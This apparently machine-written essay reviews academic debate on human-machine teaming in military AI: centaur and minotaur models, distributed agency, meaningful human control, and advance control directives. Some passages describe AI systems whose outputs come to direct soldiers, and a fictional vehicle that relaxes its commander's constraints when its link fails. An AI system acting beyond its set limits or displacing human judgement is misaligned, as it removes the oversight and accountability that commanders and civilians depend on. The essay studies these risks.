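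The technical sense of "team" is harmless when a document spells it out. Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026) make a similar point about "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous" in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, published by the US National Defense University. If commanders hear that a remotely controlled aircraft is autonomous, they may expect it to keep working when an enemy jams the link. Annett and colleagues want documents to specify which parts of a system are automatic, which a person controls from a distance and which make their own decisions. They do not discuss "team", but the same approach would suit it.

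In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) go further and would drop even the term "AI" wherever a more specific description is possible. They want writers to name the system and state whether it advises, recommends or executes. A phrase such as "an officer and a program that recommends targets" is unlikely to create false expectations. Wood and colleagues also warn that criticism of one kind of system may not apply to another. This affects Johnson's argument, because a named, talking assistant invites comparison with humans much more strongly than a ranked list of coordinates does.

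### Decisions that neither side makes alone

Ingvild Bode, who studied air defence accidents with Watts, makes almost the opposite complaint to Johnson's. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Bode (2025) argues that the British and American armed forces talk about teams but still imagine a person using a tool. They expect people to remain in charge and gain the benefits, while people and machines each do what they do best.

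Bode traces this idea to lists that systems engineers have used since at least the 1970s to divide the work that "men are better at" from the work that "machines are better at". The lists are based on the assumption that an organisation can hand a task to a machine without changing the rest of the job. But in air defence, for example, people then have to supervise the machine, and the combination can have weaknesses that neither had before.

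Bode's alternative is *distributed agency*, where agency means the capacity to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, this capacity arises from their interaction, and one cannot understand it by looking at the person and the machine separately. She borrows from a school of sociology that counts anything taking part in a process as a kind of actor, whether or not it is human. A machine can therefore count as an actor without having intentions or a conscience. Bode also points out that people design the software and label its data, so what looks like the machine's contribution already includes human choices.

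In the launcher example, engineers choose the images that train the software and the score at which it flags a vehicle. A commander sets the area. The officer makes a real decision about the flagged vehicle, but the software and its builders have determined which vehicles the officer considers. Describing this as a person using a tool leaves out how the software shaped the decision. Saying that the machine decided would also be wrong, because the officer could have refused.

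This account also poses a problem for campaigners who describe control as passing from people to machines. Burt asked which functions had moved, and the five-level scale that Bode used with Watts in 2021 is based on who selects a target and who approves it. On Bode's newer account, an officer could keep every formal power on that scale and still lose much of the ability to judge, because the important choices came earlier. She says that a human in the loop may be "ornamental". Some campaigners had partly anticipated this. Article 36's demand that people know why a system suggested an object concerns the interaction between person and system as well as who gives the final approval.

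Bode comes close to the view she criticises, that control passes between humans and machines. She arranges practices along a line from human agency to machine agency and warns that the balance can tilt towards the machine. She also asks armed forces to map their own practices along this line and decide which ones they can accept, but gives no way of measuring where a practice falls.

She suggests that a strong role for machines may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. That distinction may be of limited help, because at Minab the fatal error was already in the data when the school became a possible target.

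Distributed agency could become an excuse if everyone involved claimed that the decision belonged to the whole arrangement. Bode accepts that international law needs people who can answer for an attack, and she does not propose to hold machines responsible. She worries about what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person who had little real influence over the outcome takes the blame for what a whole system did. Johnson has the opposite fear, that people will make scapegoats of machines. Both can happen after the same strike if an officer feels less responsible and an inquiry then blames the officer for everything.

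Bode wants official documents to acknowledge explicitly that a human-machine team is a new entity, while Johnson wants soldiers to remember that their machines are not people. An armed force could satisfy both, but only by explaining what it means by a team.

### What the Pentagon asked researchers to build

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied how the language of teaming works in military research funding. They collected 7,187 US Department of Defense calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the collection, group calls reissued from year to year and sort passages by topic. Then they read a selection closely.

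They found a recurring pattern in the department's funding calls, which they call "one small problem". A call praises what a technique has achieved, admits a limitation and invites researchers to remove it. For example, a 2021 call noted the dramatic success of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, at games like chess and Go, but said it might not work on problems of practical interest. Weaknesses are thus used to justify more spending, and seldom lead the department to ask whether the approach suits war at all. The department also grew more confident. Calls from 2017 and 2018 described deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, as cripplingly fragile, and several refused proposals based on it. Later calls mentioned many of the same weaknesses but treated the spread of AI as inevitable.

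On teaming, they examine research calls from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In a 2019 call, DARPA complained that AI systems had made limited progress in understanding humans, and asked for simulated agents with social skills. In 2020 it wanted software that could estimate a person's emotions from a head-mounted camera, which does not show the wearer's face. These calls undermine the defence that "team" refers only to interdependent tasks, because on that definition a machine teammate does not need the understanding of humans that DARPA was paying to research.

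Widder and colleagues also argue that in the international debate on autonomous weapons, "human-machine teaming" serves as an assurance that people will stay in control. In their reading, armed forces present greater machine autonomy as necessary for good teamwork and then use teamwork to justify further automation.

The documents show what the Pentagon asked for, but not whether the phrase reassured anyone or changed a decision about a weapon. The researchers read selected documents closely, did not count how often the pattern occurs, and describe their analysis as indicative. Nearly every call for research, in medicine as much as in defence, reports some progress and names a remaining problem. The British government's 2024 reply to the Lords is better evidence that officials use the phrase as an assurance, because it put effective teaming and human accountability in the same sentence.

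### Control over the decision to fight

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent 20 years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, has followed claims about intelligent machines for decades. Her chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), starts from a view of autonomy close to Bode's. In her view, a particular arrangement of people and technology makes autonomy possible, and neither a person nor a machine has it alone.

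Suchman is warier than Bode of human terms for machines. Roboticists commonly say that a robot can "sense, think and act". The phrase suits an assembly-line robot whose surroundings engineers have arranged to match its sensors, but on a battlefield it suggests a kind of perception that no machine has. The law of war essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and Suchman argues that programmers cannot turn this definition into instructions for recognising a civilian. Soldiers can follow the definition because they judge how it applies to the situation in front of them. An officer who took "teammate" literally would expect the machine to make that judgement too.

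Suchman accepts that human-machine teaming can work, but only if the design gives people enough time to exercise meaningful control. She doubts that armed forces will meet this condition, because greater automation keeps shortening the time available.

Her larger argument is that this discussion is too narrow. Campaigners for meaningful human control ask what an operator knows and does during an attack. She considers their work vital, but they take the war as given. She also wants to ask what control people have over a government's decision to go to war in their name.

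For Suchman, meaningful human control might include refusing to use a weapon system at all in an illegal war. Her example is Iraq in 2003. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in which an American official asked the agency to help spy on United Nations delegates, to gain an advantage in winning support for a resolution authorising the invasion. The Observer published the story on 2 March, but the invasion went ahead. The government charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act, then dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to use it to challenge the legal basis of the war.

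The example shows a limit of the operator's point of view. Even if every crew in Iraq had understood and directed each missile perfectly, that would not have settled whether Britain should have been there. Describing people and machines as a team tends to hide this limit, because the team includes only the people who work alongside the machine.

But answering Suchman's question would still leave the campaigners' question open. A country that goes to war lawfully, with broad public support, can still give its officers stale data and a few seconds to check it. A democratic procedure also does not guarantee the outcome she would prefer, since the House of Commons voted for the invasion of Iraq. Besides votes, Suchman wants international institutions that can hold governments to account for starting wars, and serious attention to disarmament. The Lords committee's 2023 request for a larger parliamentary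 role was a small step in this direction, but it concerned autonomous weapons and not the decision to go to war.

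## Could the machine end up directing the people?

Critics of teaming have mostly asked how much a person in the team still decides. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, philosophers at Monash University in Australia and the University of Twente in the Netherlands, go further and predict that many soldiers will end up taking direction from a machine. They were arguing against Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst whose image of a team led by a person has influenced how armed forces imagine such teams.

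### Scharre's centaur

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the source of the definition Watts recommended to the Lords. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) argued that people and machines should work together because they fail in different ways. Machines are fast and precise but "brittle", meaning that they often fail badly outside the conditions their programmers planned for. People are slower but adapt better. His model was chess played by people paired with computers. Such a pair is called a *centaur*, after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body.

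According to Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea*, Scharre wants the human half of the team to oversee the machine, step in when it fails and supply moral judgement. He illustrated the need for moral judgement in a lecture covered in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. As a soldier, he had encountered a little girl, and he believed a robot programmed to obey the law of war would have shot her. He asked how anyone could write down in advance the difference between what is legal and what is right.

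### The argument for the minotaur

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, reverse the image. A *minotaur* has the head of a bull on the body of a man, and in their version AI does the thinking while people do the physical work. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI is already better at the mental work of fighting than robots are at the physical work, and it is improving faster.
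2. Organisations give machines the work that machines do well, so people will keep the physical tasks and lose many of the mental ones.
3. Once a machine is reliable enough, people will treat its advice as an order.
4. Teams that work this way will beat teams that people lead, so armed forces will adopt them.

Computers mastered chess while robots still struggled with things that small children can do, the reverse of what early AI researchers expected. In a podcast about the article, Sparrow and Henschke gave the example of walking into an office and finding a coffee cup. Mud, snow and forests are much harder for robots than an office. Armies therefore need people to move ammunition, build defences and clear buildings, and navies need them to load weapons and service engines. Software, however, can combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to find the enemy in near real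 time, a task that can be too much for people. Sparrow and Henschke think that military planners overlook this difference because the successful uncrewed systems have mostly operated in the air, where there is little to bump into and nothing to pick up.

They find the same division of labour in civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software directs workers to the items they must collect. The workers could not do the job without it, because the software assigns goods to whatever location will save time, not to fixed places. Lorry drivers increasingly follow routes assigned by an algorithm, while sensors monitor their speed and driving.

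Soldiers might treat a machine's advice as orders because of automation bias, but also because deferring to it can be rational. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and it asked companies about adding an AI "battlefield assistant". If the assistant flags a person as a threat, it may be using data from many sensors that the soldier cannot see, so ignoring it could endanger the whole squad. Sparrow and Henschke expect such advice to gain "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

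Sparrow helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, but the article weighs arguments on both sides. He and Henschke think there is a strong moral case for minotaurs, which may kill fewer of their own side by mistake and expose soldiers to less risk. They also consider the Kantian objection that a machine cannot respect the people it commands and would treat them as mere tools. They accept that human generals also send soldiers to their deaths, and that soldiers agree to this when they enlist, but they feel that something is wrong with giving a machine this authority. They add that anyone who shares this feeling should also worry about autonomous weapons, since it is hard to see why a machine that shouldn't command friendly soldiers should be allowed to decide to kill enemies.

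### What Scharre conceded

Scharre and Sparrow (2023) discussed both images in *AI*, a podcast from the US Army War College. Scharre called the minotaur a compelling image and a good concern to raise. He also gave up his original example, chess. For a time, he said, a person with a chess program could beat either one alone, but programs are now so good that "the human just gets in the way". Garry Kasparov has moved to what he calls a shepherd model, in which a person chooses the right AI system for each job and leaves it to do the work.

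This concession also affects Britain's Ministry of Defence, which used the same kind of chess to explain teaming in 2018. Chess is no longer evidence that a person improves the result, but a person may still improve it in war, which is much less orderly.

Scharre mainly replied that people choose how to use a technology. China and the United States have similar facial recognition software but use it very differently. He thinks that decisions about force are the essence of the military profession, and that some tasks may belong to people even if machines would perform them better. In his experience, military professionals are among the people most reluctant to hand over such tasks. He also pointed out that the Pentagon spent only about 1% of its budget on AI, far less than its talk about AI suggested.

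Sparrow answered that it is hard to stick to a choice if the other side's machines are winning. He also thought the centaur metaphor was partly a sales pitch, because professionals would be unlikely to buy AI if told it would take away the work they love. But one of his own stories supports Scharre. When he asked enthusiasts for autonomous weapons whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, hardly anyone said yes. The two men disagreed less than their metaphors suggest. Both wanted people to keep control of decisions about force, but Sparrow was less confident that they would.

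### When does advice amount to command?

A high rate of agreement between an officer and software cannot show who is in charge. An officer who follows the software 99 times out of 100 because it is usually right, and who would notice when it was wrong, is still in charge. In the same way, a ship's captain who changes course after every storm warning is still in command of the ship, because the captain wants to avoid storms and has good reason to trust the forecast.

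Sparrow and Henschke's phrase about orders combines three kinds of force that can exist separately. Advice has psychological force if people find it hard to resist, normative force if they have good reason to follow it, and institutional force if refusing it carries a penalty. Only institutional force closely resembles a military order. An army could create it without announcing anything, for instance by investigating every officer who overrides the software and none who accepts a mistaken recommendation. In a later podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke also raised the question of what minotaurs mean for legitimacy. A sergeant's orders bind a private because the army gave the sergeant a rank, whereas a program's output has only the authority that officers give it.

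The argument also moves between two claims, that people lose control of machines and that machines gain control of people. Scharre's example of a working centaur is C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds and needs an operator to authorise each engagement. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM and the Phalanx gun are really minotaurs, because the operator is unlikely to contradict the machine. If so, the approval is nominal, as Bode and Watts argued of air defence in some situations. But an operator who approves each engagement is not carrying out the gun's plan in the way that a warehouse worker carries out the software's.

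The answer can also depend on the size of the team under discussion. Sparrow and Henschke accept that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is "overdrawn", and that a squad led by an AI may itself be under a human officer. The team is then a minotaur to the soldiers but a centaur to the officer. The question of who leads "the team" may therefore have no single answer, though one can still ask who chose a particular target or sent a particular soldier forward.

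In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College use "minotaur drift" to mean the gradual surrender of authority to machines that people meant to oversee. Their example, Lavender, fits only in part. If superiors decided against thorough checks, as the Israeli officers said, commanders chose to give the machine authority rather than losing it gradually, and they could have taken it back.

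### Does winning settle who commands?

Much of the argument depends on the claim about competition, which has the least evidence behind it. Sparrow and Henschke assume that faster decisions win battles. Scharre takes the pressure for speed seriously. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he asked how the United States would respond if a competitor's machines made worse but faster decisions. He compared the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other too quickly for people to intervene.

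Fast decisions can also lose battles if they are bad ones. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that autonomy is most useful when communications fail and events move fast, but that it is also most dangerous then, because today's models are at their most fragile and operators are most inclined to trust them. The group wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, and presents this as a way to keep the armed forces effective. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is fair to say that an army that gives its software more authority than the software can handle may lose to a slower opponent.

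Even a real military advantage would not settle who should hold authority. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if machines follow the rules of war better than people do. Barry and Wilcox would avoid minotaur arrangements in strategy and allow them at lower levels only when a commander deliberately chooses them. Sparrow and Henschke themselves raise the possibility of an international ban. Military advantage creates a strong incentive, but armed forces and governments still decide whether to act on it, and they can attach conditions.

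### Which premises have held up since 2023?

The premise about mental work looks stronger. When Scharre argued for the centaur in 2015, he expected machines to remain limited "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. Those advances came, and neural networks now underlie most AI. Sparrow admitted in 2023 that a few years earlier he would have said AI was 30 years away from writing good philosophy essays. Since then, the use of ASGARD and Maven has shown that armed forces are handing mental work to machines. The school in Minab is a reminder that they may do so before anyone has checked how well the whole arrangement works.

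Barry and Wilcox disagree with the minotaur account of command. They say that generative AI, which learns from existing material, cannot make the inferences a commander needs when facing something unknown. They also promote their own alternative technical approach. Predictions about what AI will never do have often been wrong, and theirs would need tests on current systems before it could be strong evidence against the minotaur account.

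The premise about robots has had less scrutiny. Barry and Wilcox say that robots still lag behind, citing the military analyst Jack Watling's view that machines are unlikely to match the movements of an infantry section in the foreseeable future. But they also cite Sparrow and Henschke, so they are partly repeating an existing claim. Better robots would not necessarily restore the centaur model, in which people direct machines. Sparrow and Henschke warn that software able to cope with a muddy field might also be better at planning a battle, so machines could take over the fighting without people regaining command.

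This premise was always weak in the air, as its proponents acknowledge. A drone can already fly, search and fire, so it does not need people to act for it in combat, though crews still refuel and rearm it on the ground. The danger for pilots who lead drones is instead that they may be only formally in charge of machines that no longer need, or wait for, a real decision from them.

### The pilot and the loyal wingmen

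Christian Enemark, who gave evidence to the Lords in 2023, examines this danger in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025), which discusses armed drones that fly alongside a crewed jet. The RAF hopes to buy such drones, and the US Air Force has envisaged up to five for each jet. The pilot would give the drones general instructions, such as which way to fly and what to look for, instead of steering them, and could take over if necessary.

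Enemark sees benefits in having the supervisor nearby. A short radio link is harder to jam, and its signals arrive slightly sooner than they would by satellite. A pilot could use those few seconds to divert a missile if a civilian walked into the target area.

But the pilot also has to fly a jet, possibly under fire. Enemark imagines a drone's AI quickly producing a list of targets that includes a civilian airliner wrongly labelled as a threat. In the rush, the pilot overlooks the mistake. A director of Boeing's drone programme has acknowledged that data from the drones might overload the pilot. Enemark argues that people who cannot follow what is happening may feel they have no choice but to trust the machine. He calls this trust "forced and therefore false", because the pilot has not judged the machine trustworthy.

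One proposed remedy is to make the pilot think faster. Air forces have long given pilots drugs to keep them alert, including amphetamines in the Second World War. But drugs take time to work, and alertness alone would not let anyone follow five drones, so some military researchers are interested in brain-computer interfaces. These are devices on or inside the head that turn brain signals into commands and can send data back to the brain. Scharre wrote in 2015 that enhancing soldiers' cognition "may be essential" to managing the flood of data, though he noted the legal and ethical difficulties.

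Enemark thinks this would be the wrong remedy, for two ethical reasons. A captured pilot is normally no longer a lawful target. But a pilot with an implant might still be able to summon an armed drone from a prison cell, so the captors might kill the pilot or remove the device by force. They might treat other captured pilots the same way merely because they suspected them of having implants.

His other reason concerns moral agency, the capacity to make one's own moral choices. If the AI's data arrived directly in the pilot's brain, the pilot might no longer experience it as coming from a machine. Overriding the AI would then make little sense, because there would seem to be nothing separate to override. Enemark cites the minotaur to make the point that a device meant to keep the pilot in charge could leave the pilot following the AI.

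Supporters of these devices can reply that going without them may be worse. Enemark quotes a 2020 study from RAND, an American research organisation, which suggested that interfaces could become the only way for people to keep pace with machines and stay involved in decisions. Supporters can also propose designs that address each of his reasons. A link that worked only through equipment in the cockpit would be useless to a captured pilot. An interface that carried commands out of the brain but no data into it would avoid much of the risk of the pilot's thoughts blending with the machine's output.

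The reply about prisoners works in principle, but only if the captors believe it. The other design, a one-way link, would save the time it takes to press a button, but most of the pilot's difficulty lies in working out whether the object on the screen is an airliner. Speeding up that judgement would probably mean sending information into the brain, so Enemark's objection would apply again. Neither Enemark nor his opponents have direct evidence, because nobody has used these devices in combat.

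His own recommendation, that unenhanced pilots should be able to meaningfully control the drones, also has a gap. If pilots cannot keep up, following it would require fewer drones, slower AI or tighter limits on what a drone may attack. But he had already set aside slowing the AI because that could conflict with the need to outpace an enemy. His conclusion may still be right, but an air force that adopted it would have to accept some military disadvantage.

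### One jet and four drones

Drones of this kind do not need instructions for every movement. In CODE, an American project described on the defence website War on the Rocks, one person supervises a group of aircraft with commands such as "orbit here". The aircraft rely more on their autonomous features when an enemy disrupts communications.

Suppose a pilot leads four armed drones against an air defence network. Software assigns a target to each drone and a task to the pilot's own jet. No drone fires without the pilot's approval, and the pilot needs 15 seconds to check a target properly. The figures are invented.

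| What the software proposes | Time to answer | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|
| One drone attacks a radar on an empty hill | 90 seconds | Study the drone's video, compare it with the briefing, and refuse or choose another target |
| Each drone fires at one of four approaching aircraft | 20 seconds | Check one target, and guess about the other three |
| The jet turns towards a second radar to draw its attention away from the drones | 5 seconds | Obey, or break a plan without knowing what else depends on it |

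The pilot has real authority over the attack on the hill, even when agreeing with the software, because there is time to find a mistake and any refusal would be informed.

The rule and the button stay the same with the four aircraft, but three of the four approvals are only a formality because the pilot hasn't checked those aircraft. The pilot can still stop those shots but can't judge whether to. If one of the unchecked aircraft is an airliner, the pilot knows only what the software has displayed. Refusing all three shots would spare the airliner but might let a real attacker through.

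When the software instructs the pilot to turn, the team becomes a "minotaur" for that moment, with the machine directing the human. Whether the instruction amounts to an order depends on how the squadron reviews the pilot's response after landing. If pilots must justify every refusal but never an acceptance, they will soon learn to treat the software's proposals as orders.

If removing two drones meant the software could propose only two attacks at once, one aircraft would go unchecked instead of three. A commander could do more by forbidding the drones, before take-off, to fire at anything in a civilian air corridor. That rule would protect an airliner there whatever the pilot decided. It would give the commander real authority over that part of the attack, but the pilot's approval would still be a formality.

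## How do defenders say teaming keeps judgement and accountability with people?

Defenders of teaming draw different lessons from cases like the airliner in the civil air corridor. Some want a person to judge every attack as it comes, while machines do the preparation. Others think people can judge in advance, by setting limits on a machine, and then answer for whatever it does. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy allows both approaches, but a weapon can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

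### Machines process, people judge

The most familiar defence, which underlies Scharre's centaur, the 2018 concept note and the 2024 RUSI guide, is that software sorts the data while people decide what it means and whether to act on it. The strongest version of this defence is that teaming gives people more control than they had before, because an officer who no longer spends hours watching video has more time and better information for the decision. On this view, accountability needs no new theory, because the officer who considered and approved an attack can answer for it, as officers did before the software existed.

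Defenders want people to keep making very hard judgements about the use of force. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) retell a case from an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. The law requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion, but that does not settle the choice. Software might estimate the damage from a bomb, but it cannot settle how much extra danger soldiers should accept for the sake of families who may not be there.

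Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that the officer gets to judge. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022), who does not oppose autonomous weapons in general, describes how testing can undermine the officer's role. Armed forces test targeting software together with trained operators, as they should. If the pair make too many mistakes, developers often change the display or the training until operators reliably reach the outcome the developers consider right. Davidovic imagines software that recognises targets better than people do, and testers who keep distrusting it when the target is beside something that looks like a school bus but is not one. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen. Operators then accept more of the software's correct recommendations and the results improve, but it is less clear that the operators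 control anything.

Davidovic's example is even more troubling than she suggests. The developers in it know afterwards that there was no school bus. In a real attack there might be one, and the screen would no longer show the detail that made the testers hesitate. The operator could still refuse the strike but would have no reason to. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) separates control from judgement for a similar reason: someone may control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgement if they approve its recommendations by "reflexively pressing a button".

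The division of labour doesn't guarantee the extra time either. If software halves the work of preparing a target, a commander can use the time saved to examine each target more closely or to prepare twice as many. American leaders chose more targets in the campaign that destroyed the school in Minab. It is sensible to aim for machines to do the processing and people the judging, but whether a team achieves this depends on decisions about displays, training and pace.

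### A pattern for handing a decision back

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO treat human control as a design problem. Their rule is that only people make moral decisions, which they define as any decisions that affect human values, including privacy and safety as well as life. People must have enough time, information and awareness of the situation to decide well. A machine may carry out a decision a person has already made, as when a guided torpedo hits the ship that the crew who fired it chose.

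To apply the rule, they use *team design patterns*, which are reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. Each pattern sets out who does which task and when a task changes hands. One of them, with a surveillance drone as the example, runs as follows:

1. Planners decide that the drone will search an area at low altitude.
2. The drone flies the search by itself. While it is over empty ground, this is not a moral task.
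3. A person monitors the flight for anything that would make it one.
4. Civilians appear. A low flight searches the area more thoroughly but intrudes on their privacy, so the person takes over the decision.
5. The person weighs the two values and either keeps the drone low or sends it higher.

The task returns to the person only if they notice the civilians. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that, to be ready to take over, this person must be available and already understand the situation. They compare a bad handover to a self-driving car that suddenly gives control to the driver in difficult traffic, so that the driver takes the blame for a design fault.

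Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest three measures for testing such a design in a laboratory. Researchers can use questionnaires and interviews to find out whether people felt in control. They can check whether the person had the expertise, time and awareness to make the right decision. They can also ask team members afterwards whether the team's decisions were ethically appropriate. The answers may conflict. A drone operator who never noticed a second group of civilians might feel fully in control and stand by every choice, and only the check on awareness would reveal the problem. Asking the team to assess its own ethics also leaves out the people under the drone, although van Diggelen and colleagues would consult representatives of civilians earlier, when designers work out what could go wrong.

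They tried an early version of a human-robot team on eight soldiers. Each soldier walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had wrecked a block of flats. In the scenario, each team had three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots, with orders to find victims or gather intelligence. The robots were unarmed because the Dutch defence ministry did not envisage arming them.

Several of the soldiers said that control mattered but that they did not want to approve robots' actions all the time. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot was friendly or hostile. At a workshop a week later, they said that robots should have a supporting role and that people should remain responsible.

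The researchers had not yet settled on any of their patterns, so the trial does not show whether the handover described above works. Eight people's reactions to a search without weapons are also weak evidence about decisions to kill. But the complaint about workload is still interesting, because the soldiers were resisting the constant approval that an "in the loop" rule would require. Van Diggelen and colleagues concluded that making more of the decisions before the mission would be one remedy.

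Critics' strongest reply is that the pattern still depends on a person watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. Bode and Watts found this role close to impossible in some air defence situations, and van Diggelen and colleagues themselves call acting as a failsafe "dull and time-consuming". They describe a variant in which the machine recognises morally sensitive situations and alerts the person. That would help with boredom, but if the machine failed to recognise the civilians, the person would not know there was a decision to make.

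Sorting tasks into moral and other kinds also raises problems. Bode warns against seeing human-machine interaction as a straightforward problem to solve, because targeting decisions take shape in many places and across many connected systems. Read strictly, the Dutch rule would forbid software to rank targets, since it excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Yet van Diggelen and colleagues accept software that estimates harm to civilians, provided that a person works closely with it, even though such an estimate is useful only if it influences the decision. They acknowledge that drawing the line between making a decision and carrying it out takes expert judgement, and that their patterns cannot guarantee control.

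### Signing before the fight

In another of the Dutch patterns, a person makes the moral decision during preparation and the machine then follows it. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) builds a fuller defence on this idea in *Meaningful Human Command*. She starts with a demand from Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, that whoever authorises lethal force must have enough time to deliberate. She argues that a cyberattack or missile attack leaves no time for this. A long undersea patrol leaves plenty, but so little happens that nobody can keep paying attention, and a large swarm gives a person too much to follow at once. She therefore proposes that people deliberate beforehand.

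Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. In an *advance control directive*, a commander would state what a machine may do while nobody can intervene.

Preparing a directive would take a team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run the mission repeatedly on a computer, slowing down a fast system so that people could examine each step and speeding up a slow one so that their attention did not wander. They would use these runs to decide which actions to allow and what should trigger them. The commander would then sign the directive. During the mission, the machine would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, act within the directive's limits and keep a record, which the commander would receive once communications resumed.

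Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain:

- a description of the machine and its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the types of mission it may carry out
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer
- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged machine
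- the records it must keep for later review

A commander might authorise the aircraft that hunts a missile launcher to search one valley until noon, allow it to attack only a particular type of launcher, and forbid any attack within 300 metres of a building. These limits would be more specific than anything in Britain's published policy. Devitt argues that if such a weapon is justified, it should have a directive that sets out the justification so that others can examine it. She does not claim that such a weapon would be justified.

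Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. Considerable evidence shows that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and people cannot discuss every possibility in advance. She replies that machines, unlike patients, will not change their minds, and that armed forces can restrict what the machines do. This only partly answers the problem, because commanders cannot restrict what the enemy or civilians will do. In Devitt's own example, software reports with 95% confidence that it sees an enemy lorry, but the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it.

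The comparison has two other weaknesses. Patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander's directive authorises harm to other people, who have not agreed to it. In a hospital, a relative or doctor can interpret the directive when something unexpected happens, but nobody can do this for an autonomous weapon that has lost contact.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take a different view of how much to decide beforehand. In a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, they argue that "meaningful human control" requires too much supervision when speed matters and an enemy can jam communications. They would extend to machines the *mission command* approach that many Western armies, including Britain's, say they use with people. A commander states the mission's purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose how to achieve it.

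They illustrate this with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot reach him, and the commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one with some cover. The vehicle must put concealment before speed, and must contact the commander with a recommendation before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time.

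Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, adding 2% or 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it sets off anyway. The commander hears of this when the vehicle is already partway round and approves, and the soldier reaches hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working properly, because a good human subordinate would probably have done the same. It is hard to disagree in this case, but they also say the lost link required the vehicle to "relax directed mission constraints" to serve the commander's larger purpose. If the commander of the launcher hunt had issued the 300-metre rule as a constraint that could be relaxed in this way, and the launcher drove into a village just as the link failed, similar reasoning could lead the aircraft to fire. Some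 limits would have to be absolute. Hepworth and colleagues want legal and ethical guardrails, but their story does not show how a commander would tell a machine which limits it can relax.

They also use the story as evidence. An earlier American assessment had been undecided about whether machines could follow several principles of mission command, such as acting on a commander's intent or showing disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change most of these verdicts to yes, partly because the imaginary vehicle in their story followed the principles. Neither they nor Devitt tested their scheme with real commanders. The closest thing to a user study in the 2026 chapter is Lushenko and Sparrow's finding that American military cadets were more willing to deploy in centaur teams than in minotaur teams. This does not show whether either arrangement keeps people in control.

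The critics' best answer is about what happens after the commander has given orders. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) summarises the objections of Asaro and Noel Sharkey, who argue that these weapons cannot follow the reasoning the law requires about necessity, civilians and proportionality, or adapt when something morally important changes around them. This is a particularly serious problem for mission command, which relies on subordinates to understand when the plan no longer fits. A human subordinate is also responsible in their own right and can refuse an unlawful order, so replacing them with a machine removes someone who could have judged the attack and answered for it.

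Defenders can reply that some attacks, such as a torpedo attack on a warship in an empty sea, need little adaptation. But deciding in advance becomes harder to justify as a machine searches a wider area for longer. Hepworth and colleagues still say their approach requires greater autonomy, because a machine that can do only a few things would be of little use to a commander.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

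In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Wood (2026) argues that people can control and be responsible for out-of-the-loop weapons, which he calls "off the loop". They do this by limiting how they use the weapon and what it may attack, and by making a definite decision to launch it.

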